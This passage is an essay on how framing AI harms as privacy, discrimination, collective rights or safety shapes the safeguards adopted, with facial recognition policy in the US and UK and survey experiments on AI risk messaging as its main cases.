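# How the Framing of AI Harms Shapes Which Safeguards Get Adopted

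## What a frame is, and four ways of describing AI harm

Artificial intelligence systems now screen job applicants, score prospective tenants, search camera footage for faces and keep children company, and governments have begun to write rules for them. One city bans a technology, while another requires a yearly audit. A national law may require consent, require testing before release, or give injured people a right to sue. A safeguard is any adopted rule or practice meant to prevent harm from AI.

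Which safeguard a government adopts depends on money, institutions and who holds office. It may also depend on how people first described the harm. Opponents of a street camera can call it an invasion of privacy, a source of racial error, an imposition on a neighbourhood or a physical danger, and the obvious remedy changes with the complaint. Scholars call this a frame, a way of describing an issue that picks out a problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy.

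### Entman's definition

Those four parts come from the American communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, or more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, in order to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment or recommend a remedy. His example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters treated civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four parts, and its frame may not influence how readers think.

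Entman's best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who saw this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second version described the same programmes by how many people would die. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of those who saw this version chose the certain option, although the outcomes were the same. When describing the same issue differently changes people's opinions, the change is called a framing effect.

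Entman concluded from this that what a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. He cited surveys on AIDS from the early 1990s. Most Americans supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Each wording left out the consideration that would have favored the other position.

### Framing, attention and new facts

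Agenda setting and new evidence can also change opinion, and both are easy to mistake for framing. Suppose a city council buys a network of cameras that read licence plates and compare passing faces with a police watchlist. If the local paper puts the purchase on its front page for a week, more residents will come to think of cameras as an important issue, which communication scholars call agenda setting. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) explains that agenda setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they think about it. If a reporter then discovers that the system often picks out the wrong person, residents who change their minds because of the report are responding to new evidence. Framing happens when a speaker ties cameras that everybody already knows about to a particular idea, such as a search without a warrant.

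In practice, framing is hard to separate from new facts. Scheufele and Tewksbury complained that researchers often compare a message about an issue's financial risks with one about its social consequences and call the difference a framing effect. They argued that these messages differ in content, and that if this counts as framing, so does nearly all persuasion. The disease experiment meets their strict standard, but most real campaigning about AI does not, because a leaflet about privacy contains different information from one about racial bias. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take a broader view in their review of the psychology, treating framing as an unavoidable feature of communication and its effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different things.

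Entman's broad sense is more useful for following a campaign into law, since campaigners change the facts they present as well as the wording. But it makes the effects of the two hard to separate. When opinion shifts after a campaign about biased cameras, the error rates may have caused the shift, and the word "discrimination" may have added little.

### Diagnosis, solution and call to act

Entman was mainly concerned with news, while the sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford studied protest movements. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) describe three framing tasks for a movement's organisers. They must explain what is wrong and who is to blame (diagnostic framing), propose a solution and a plan for getting it (prognostic framing), and give people a reason to join in (motivational framing). The first two line up fairly well with Entman's problem, cause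 and remedy, but his list has no call to act, since a newspaper can describe a problem without asking its readers to do anything.

Appeals meant to motivate people can backfire when the subject is alarming. In the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, activists who dwelt on the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it, and recovered by talking about duty instead. The movement agreed that nuclear weapons were a menace, but its groups quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers.

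Disputes about blame matter because, as Benford and Snow cautiously report, the causes a movement identifies tend to narrow the solutions that seem reasonable to its members. Writing about generative AI and Black communities shows the same pattern. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied Entman's four functions to 28 articles, opinion pieces and policy papers, and compared them with 91 research papers. Both groups of writers were worried about harm to the same people, but those writing for the public traced it to historical and systemic forces, while researchers mostly traced it no further than the dataset and recommended technical repairs. The contrast is probably sharper than it would be across scholarship as a whole, because the study searched only computing venues, where technical answers are more likely.

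### One camera system, four complaints

Four frames recur in arguments about AI, and the city's cameras can illustrate all of them.

The privacy frame describes the harm as the collection, exposure or misuse of information about people. A resident using it might object that the police now have a record of every car that stopped outside a clinic last Tuesday. The discrimination frame describes the harm as worse errors or outcomes for people of a certain race, sex, age or other protected group. A resident using this frame might object that the software mistakes Black residents for suspects more often than white residents, or that most of the cameras are in Black districts.

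In the collective-rights frame, the harm falls on a group, such as a workforce, a neighbourhood or a people, that should decide together. Residents might not object to the cameras themselves but still resent that the council never asked them. In the safety frame, the harm is injury, death or catastrophe caused by a dangerous product or an uncontrolled system. For example, a false match from the cameras could send armed officers after the wrong driver.

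| Frame | Who suffers | Who is to blame | What would count as a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Anyone who passes a camera | The city that keeps the records and the vendor that shares them | Consent or a warrant, quick deletion, limits on sharing |
| Discrimination | The group with more false matches or more cameras | The vendor that sold skewed software and the police who chose the sites | Audits of error rates by group, a ban on unequal use, a right to sue |
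| Collective rights | The neighbourhood as a whole | The council that bought the system without asking | A local vote, a residents' board with a veto, shared control of the data |
| Safety | People hurt when the system fails | The manufacturer, and the department that acted on an unchecked alert | Testing before use, a human check on each match, incident reports, withdrawal of faulty models |

A fix for one complaint may do nothing for another. If the vendor evens out its error rates, it answers the charge of discrimination but may worsen the privacy problem, since an obvious way to improve the software is to collect more photographs of the people it gets wrong. Deleting records after a day doesn't help a driver whom the police stopped within minutes. Residents could vote for inaccurate cameras. Removing the cameras would satisfy all four sets of critics, but the city would lose whatever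 good the cameras did.

The mayor and other supporters of the cameras would also invoke "safety", pointing to stolen cars and missing children. They would mean safety from crime, whereas the safety frame concerns danger from the system itself. Their argument is a counter-frame, a rival description that opponents offer to discredit or displace a frame. The four frames also overlap. A cluster of cameras in one Black district fits both the discrimination frame, where the natural complainant is a person who can show unequal treatment, and the collective-rights frame, where it is the district acting together.

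Organisations often choose a frame because of what they exist to do. The Council of Europe's *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), written for the organisation's anti-discrimination department, covers only discrimination. Its introduction excludes privacy questions about the personal data behind AI, and its recommendations are for organisations that use AI, equality bodies and human rights monitors. A data protection office writing on the same subject would presumably have made different recommendations.

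Official bodies can also play down harm without denying it. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published and found that the committees emphasized benefits over risks. The committees also treated risks as isolated, while academics tend to connect them to social conditions. The study compared the reports with a catalogue of risks drawn largely from academic work, so part of the gap simply reflects differences between legislators and academics. But these reports inform bills, and a committee that sees risks as separate and limited has less reason to recommend a broad law.

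### Several frames in one document

Politicians rarely use only one frame. In July 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, published a plan for AI legislation called the *AI Accountability Agenda*. It has six parts, on workers, children, civil rights, healthcare, data centres and wealth. Each part sets out a "threat", a "human cost" and a "solution", which is close to Entman's scheme, and in most parts much of the moral judgment comes through the story of one or two people. In the civil rights part, a Massachusetts woman loses a flat because an algorithm gave her a low score, even though her references showed that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The introduction calls on Congress to regulate AI now.

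The bills show how closely the remedies follow the complaints:

- **Privacy:** the Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit the personal information that employers collect and let employees see and correct it.
- **Discrimination:** the AI Civil Rights Act would require independently audited assessments of bias, prohibit discriminatory algorithms and let people appeal to a human being.
- **Safety:** the Warehouse Worker Protection Act would prohibit work quotas fast enough to injure people, and the Right to Override Act would protect nurses and doctors who disagree with an AI recommendation.

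The agenda's proposals match its language much less closely where that language is collective. The three bills under the heading of giving power back to workers, as Markey's staff describe them, impose duties on employers and give rights to individual employees. None would let a workforce bargain over the software or vote on it. The agenda also includes a complaint about data centres in communities that "never consented to host them", but the proposed remedy is a certificate from the federal government. The tax proposal in the last part, which concerns who profits from AI, does not fit any of the four frames.

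A frame can also attract allies. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) announced that Markey and four members of the House had introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in partnership with the committee. None of these proposals is a safeguard yet. When Senator Markey's office (2026) released the agenda, one of its children's privacy bills had passed the Senate and the data centre bill was still a discussion draft.

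Markey said that the conversation about AI had dwelt too long on what comes next and that people needed answers to "what's happening right now". That October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington focused instead on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. She proposed mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. None of Markey's six parts is specific to frontier models.

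### From description to rule

When a description of harm ends up in law, it has usually gone through several steps. Campaigners or officials describe the harm, and some of the public come to see it their way. Groups that care about that kind of harm form a coalition and take their case to a court or legislature. Judges or legislators then write a rule whose text may or may not include the original complaint. In the city with the cameras, a privacy campaign might lead to a clause that requires police to delete plate records after 30 days.

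Campaigns can skip steps, since a lawsuit does not need majority public support and a well-connected lobby may not need a coalition. Existing laws also influence framing. A lawyer in a state with a strong discrimination statute and no privacy statute has good reason to describe the cameras as discriminatory.

Political scientists have looked most closely at the early part of this route. De Boef, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005), in *All Frames Are Not Equal*, argue that most frames only harden existing divisions, and that the frames that might change policy raise a new question opponents can accept without admitting they were wrong. To test this, they gave people newspaper stories about the death penalty that made a moral case for it, made a moral case against it, or pointed out that courts sometimes convict innocent people. The moral stories reinforced what readers already believed, while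 both supporters and opponents were receptive to the story about innocence. This is evidence about how readers think, but it doesn't show that the innocence frame changes the law.

They also describe the historical case of the pesticide industry. From 1900 to 1956, over 90 percent of American magazine stories about it were positive in an average year. In 1957 the share fell from 78 to 36 percent, and it averaged 20 percent from then until 1990. The figures show a sharp change in how journalists described pesticides, but they cannot separate that change from whatever events prompted it.

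With AI, the effect of a frame is even harder to isolate, because campaigners choose the frames they expect to win with. Scheufele and Tewksbury recount that the Republican pollster Frank Luntz was testing phrases on focus groups for members of Congress in the 1990s. When a privacy campaign ends in a privacy law, the frame may have produced the law, or the campaigners may have correctly guessed what legislators would pass. Benford and Snow found that accounts of contests between frames tended to argue circularly that the winners had the most resonant frame, and they could name only one systematic study that weighed framing against other causes.

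## Facial recognition: how the named harm decides the remedy

Facial recognition software scores how alike two photographs of faces are. Police use it after a crime to search arrest photographs for a face caught on camera. In some places they also use it live, with cameras that scan everybody who walks past and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Since 2018 campaigners have attacked the software as racially biased, as mass surveillance, or often both. Governments and companies have responded with bans, pauses, warrants, accuracy tests and consent rules, and the response has often matched the complaint. The software also improved greatly over those years, and some arguments changed as a result.

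### The audit behind the bias complaint

The best-known figures on bias come from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. About 80 percent of the people in one existing test set and 86 percent in another had lighter skin, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

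They then ran the portraits through products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

A company that published only the first column could have called its product ready for sale. The usually quoted figures, 34.7 percent and 0.8 percent, come from two different products, though the gap within IBM's product was just as wide.

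Some of the African portraits had worse lighting and more varied poses, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were consistent and included many lighter- and darker-skinned people. In this set, Microsoft's software made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women.

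Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately software guesses someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising them, and left open whether the same gaps in accuracy would appear in identification. Their figures were therefore only indirect evidence about police searches.

The companies responded by improving the software. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse, with error rates for darker women of 31.37 percent and 22.50 percent.

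A commentator in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cautioned that the second study does not prove the first one caused the improvements. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't settle the question either, because there are no 2017 scores to show whether they had also improved. But Microsoft described in a blog post after the audit how it had changed its training data and testing, so the improvements were probably not all coincidence, and public embarrassment may have contributed.

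### The company pauses of 2020

Amazon was meanwhile selling its own face-matching software, Rekognition, to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, when the company recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU replied that a product with such a default was dangerous in itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* uses the exchange to show how much depends on the user. The exchange also shows how quickly a dispute about discrimination can turn into one about a software setting.

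In June 2020, two weeks after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition, and condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. That month, Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year, a pause it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

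The evidence of bias was already two years old when the protests began, so the audits cannot explain the timing of the pauses. They probably do help to explain why companies under pressure over racism chose this product to give up. The pauses did little to cut off supply, because other companies, including Clearview AI, kept selling to police.

### What official tests find now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching software that companies submit, and in 2019 it reported that most of the algorithms it examined performed differently across demographic groups. Accuracy has since improved sharply. By March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system for comparing two arrest photographs missed about one in 500 true matches, at a setting that wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons. When comparing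 a visa photograph with an image from a kiosk camera, it missed about one in 30. Images from street cameras are often even harder to match.

Large gaps between groups remain. Among the ten best systems in March 2025, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur even with excellent photographs, and that one possible cause is too few people from a group in the training data. The ratios are large partly because the error rates are small, and the test uses country of birth as a rough stand-in for race. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times in practice. A ratio of 23 hardly matters for unlocking a phone but matters much more when police compare somebody's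 face with millions of others.

British police run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software they use, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the study reported that it found the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person was in the database. The *Summary* also said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gave the false positive rates as 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people overall and 9.9 percent for Black women.

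Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of it in September 2024 and raised the confidence threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the data protection regulator, the ICO, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office.

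The Home Office chose to buy a new algorithm, which it described in November 2026 as "without bias". The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the algorithm's laboratory test reported only that it shows no significant demographic variation at some settings. The *Summary* also left police able to consider changing those settings nationally, as a matter of operational policy. Police had used a similar discretion in 2024 to bring the bias back.

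### Does a bias complaint invite better surveillance?

Powles (2018), writing with Helen Nissenbaum in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that treating bias as a computing problem hides its social causes. Even fixing the bias could do harm, since adding more women of colour to the training data for facial recognition would help designers in "perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification" and would make minorities easier to track. They worried most that arguing over bias crowds out larger questions, including, as cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues* summarises them, whether anyone should build such systems at all. They called for accountability from outside the companies, along with the power to stop a harmful system.

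Much of what happened later fits this argument. Companies criticised for bias in 2018 improved their products, and the Home Office bought a new algorithm, which police forces can start using in 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' report excludes mass surveillance from its scope. Most of its advice concerns better data, better measurement and stricter rules for operators, though it also recommends restricting uses where the harm outweighs the benefit.

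The British threshold is an awkward case for Powles and Nissenbaum, however. For one month, a measure against bias cut the number of searches that produced suspects by three quarters. That restricted the police, and the forces objected to it for that reason. A demand for equal accuracy can limit surveillance if the authorities have to meet it with the software they already own.

The main reply to the critique is that evidence of bias persuaded people whom privacy arguments had not. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, has called bias audits "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" on AI harms. In Boston, the police commissioner, William Gross, told a council hearing in June 2020 that he had no interest in the technology until it was completely accurate, and that as an African American he could be misidentified. American regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using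 facial recognition in its stores for five years, citing higher rates of false matches in those that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

In the most recent example, police in Essex, in eastern England, suspended live facial recognition in March 2026 after academics found its cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). By then the cameras had scanned 2.5 million faces, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group that had long opposed them as mass surveillance. The privacy objection had applied since the first day of scanning, but the force stopped only after the finding of bias.

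This is good evidence that a bias finding can lead to a pause, but weaker evidence that bias is the better argument overall. A police force that stops using software because of a fault has a reason to start again once the fault is fixed, and Gross's objection had the same limit.

### What campaigners asked for

Campaigners who wanted a ban therefore needed an argument that would still hold if the software improved. The ACLU of Massachusetts made one in the campaign it launched in 2019, describing face surveillance as dangerous "when it works, and when it doesn't". The first half refers to the tracking of people whom the software identifies correctly, and the second to misidentification, including the wrongful arrests that followed bad matches. The campaign asked the state for a moratorium and backed local bans.

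The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, relied more on privacy arguments. Its About Face campaign, also from 2019, urged local governments to stop using face surveillance. The EFF has asked less of private companies, wanting them to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints.

Amnesty International began its Ban the Scan campaign in New York in January 2021. It framed the harm as discrimination but asked for a complete ban on the use, development and sale of facial recognition for mass surveillance. It could ask for a ban because its complaint about race went well beyond error rates. It argued that the technology strengthens policing that is already racist, and its later mapping found more cameras in New York neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations, a disparity that even error-free software would not change.

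British groups have changed their emphasis to suit the occasion. In August 2025 eleven organisations asked London's Metropolitan Police not to use live facial recognition cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, which celebrates African-Caribbean culture. The Guardian's *Facial recognition cameras too racially biased to use at Notting Hill carnival* (2025) quoted their warning about "racial bias". Big Brother Watch's *Don't use facial recognition at Notting Hill carnival, rights groups tell police* reports that they also cited the case of Shaun Thompson, an anti-violence volunteer whom officers held for half an hour after a false match.

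A year later many of the same groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police, which was about to begin using a camera van, and this time they opened with surveillance. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Nottinghamshire Police on LFR* (2026) objects that the technology also affects people whom police are not looking for. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, summed up this concern as an escalation that treats everyone as a suspect. The signatories, which included Race Equality First as well as privacy groups, asked the force to halt its plans.

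Across these campaigns and the laws that followed, the arguments and remedies line up roughly as follows.

| Main argument | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning is harmful even when it is accurate | Ban | San Francisco, 2019 |
| The software is unfair and the law is not ready | Pause | Microsoft, 2020; Essex Police, 2026 |
| Police search people's faces without good cause | Warrant or court order | Washington state and Massachusetts, 2020 |
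| The software makes more mistakes with some groups | Accuracy threshold | Virginia, 2022 |
| Companies take people's faceprints without asking | Consent | Illinois, 2008 |

Remedies match named harms less neatly in practice than they do in a table. Washington's law requires a warrant for live tracking in most cases, but it also requires vendors to allow independent tests of their software for unfair differences between groups. Microsoft, which had just been criticised for bias, supported the law.

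### City bans and their reversals

San Francisco's supervisors voted in May 2019 to bar the city's own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. They also required departments to get their approval before acquiring other surveillance tools. In the ordinance, they found that facial recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's freedom from constant government monitoring. Because they cited both harms, their vote cannot show which one persuaded them. The ban also required little change, because the police said they were not using the technology.

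Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer, and Boston in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by also banning private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Minneapolis banned its police from using it in February 2021, with no votes against, nine months after Floyd's death. Most of these cities are strongly liberal, and several acted at the height of the protests over police racism, so politics and timing could account for much of the campaigns' apparent success.

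The retreat began soon afterwards. In 2021 Virginia had stopped local police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In 2022 legislators allowed it again, provided the software had found at least 98 percent of true matches in a NIST test and showed minimal variation in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Powles and Nissenbaum had feared this sequence, in which meeting a fairness standard becomes the condition for lifting a restriction. The 98 percent threshold is also an odd safeguard against wrongful arrest, because it measures how often the software misses the right person, while the larger demographic gaps are in how often it picks the wrong one.

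The New Orleans council banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, amid a rise in violent crime, it let police request searches in violent cases. Concern about crime, the usual argument against such bans, seems to have mattered more in this reversal than any improvement in accuracy. California let its three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

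Some of the remaining bans have not fully stopped police from using facial recognition. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, although the city council's rules did not allow this.

Congress has not passed a national rule. Senator Markey and his allies first introduced a bill in 2020 to suspend federal use of facial recognition until Congress authorises it, and have reintroduced it since. In New York, state legislators have proposed a ban on police use, while city council members have proposed bills against the use of facial recognition by shops, venues and landlords. The council bills followed reports that Madison Square Garden was using the technology to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner.

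### Britain's roll-out

Britain, by contrast, has no law specifically about police facial recognition, although in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use. By March 2026 at least 13 forces had used live facial recognition. Statewatch's *England: Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* counted four forces that had started within about six months. London's police planned fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

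The government defends facial recognition almost entirely as protection from crime. Ministers open the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) with 962 arrests that the Metropolitan Police recorded in a year. During a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, over 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. Supporters can point to the arrests of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and opponents to the hundreds of thousands of people scanned. The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year, but that comparison cannot show that the cameras caused the fall.

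Campaigners used the consultation to press for limits. Big Brother Watch complained in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread without specific legislation. Liberty asked in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* for a model inspired by the EU's AI Act, which restricts live facial recognition by police.

Ministers responded on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promising compulsory independent tests for bias by age, gender or race, and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. A specific law would require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that officers could deploy cameras only where they believed wanted people might be present.

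The discrimination complaint thus led to a direct remedy, a test that software must pass. The privacy complaint was only partly remedied, because police may still scan everyone in a busy street from a van if they expect a suspect there. The government does not present the framework as a way to reduce surveillance, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists among its purposes "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" that make policing more effective.

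*UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the government's surveillance camera commissioner backed the plan but wanted more detail on oversight, and that the new rules are to be introduced through the Police Reform Bill. The safeguards still need Parliament's approval. The government has already invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

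## What message tests show about AI risk and public opinion

Essex Police stopped scanning faces after academics found racial bias, but nobody can know what a new privacy complaint would have done instead. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear different descriptions and comparing their responses. Researchers have run several on AI. Advocacy groups have also run polls, message rankings and focus groups, which can look much the same in a press release but answer different questions.

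### How a framing experiment works

In a message test, a researcher randomly assigns a few thousand people to groups. One group might read an article about street cameras and privacy, another might read one about street cameras and racial error, and a control group reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions on a numerical scale, such as 1 (strongly oppose the cameras) to 7 (strongly support them). Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics and earlier opinions. If the privacy group averages 3.7 and the control group 4.0, the article lowered support by 0.3 points.

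Chance alone can produce a small gap, so researchers calculate how often it would produce one at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call a result significant if chance would do so less than 5 percent of the time. A study with dozens of comparisons will get a few significant results by chance, so careful researchers adjust their figures to allow for this.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event, who were asked beforehand and again afterward whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. The event probably strengthened people's views, but there was no control group, and some may have answered differently only because they were answering a second time. The audience was also more likely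 to agree than other groups. In a 2023 poll with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40 percent did.

In a message ranking, people see several messages and pick the strongest. The result can help a campaign choose a message, but it cannot show that any of them changes minds, because there is no comparison group that saw none. Rewording a poll question comes closer to an experiment if the pollster randomly assigns respondents to the different wordings and keeps the policy the same, but pollsters often change the policy too.

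### When people hear both sides

Most framing experiments show each person one side of an argument, though people rarely encounter political issues that way. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) varied how many arguments people read and how strong those arguments were. People who read only that a plan to limit a city's growth would preserve open space became more supportive of it, while those who read only that it would raise costs became less supportive. When people read equally strong arguments on opposite sides, the effects largely cancelled out. A strong argument outweighed a weak one even when the weak one appeared more often. In later work, Chong and Druckman spread the messages over days or weeks and found that most people followed the most recent one, because the effects of earlier messages had faded.

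Residents of Croydon and New Orleans who heard about false matches also heard about arrests, which is a reason to discount any test that presents a privacy or bias message on its own.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages about AI and automation in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic speech warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two.

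In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The competition between the two arguments is clearer in the reasons people gave. The pessimistic speech made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, compared with 5.5 points for the balanced speech. The optimistic speech made pro-market arguments 8.3 points more common, compared with 2.9 points for the balanced speech. Each argument still had an effect when people heard both, but it was less than half as large.

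The speeches mostly swayed people who initially disagreed with them. Optimistic speeches reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and warnings about jobs had the most effect on optimists. In the death penalty experiment by De Boef and colleagues, by contrast, moral arguments reinforced what readers already believed, perhaps because opinions about AI are less settled. Only 24 percent of the control group knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

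### Extinction warnings and present harms

Powles and Nissenbaum worried that arguing about bias crowds out larger questions about surveillance. Critics of the AI safety movement similarly say that speculation about human extinction diverts attention from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes, and that this benefits technology companies.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

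In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which made it harder to fit their hypotheses to the results.

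The first study asked people how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two ideas, so they then asked separately how likely a harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study included all three measures. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in scale points, with an asterisk marking effects that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

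| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
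| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The results do not suggest that the headlines distracted people from present harms, since only one figure in the last four rows is negative. That fall of 0.42, in the second study, narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the same measure rose slightly in the larger third study. The only significant effect on present harms was an increase in concern in the first study.

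The evidence therefore gives the distraction complaint little support, though the paper's title slightly overstates the results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones. Whatever they had read, participants considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two as about equally serious if they happened.

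Reading five headlines in one sitting is also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The critics were partly complaining about institutions, and a survey of people's beliefs cannot show where a foundation's grants go or what a parliamentary committee puts on its agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A ministry could be distracted in the way critics describe even while the public worries about all these harms at once.

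### Jobs and children above extinction

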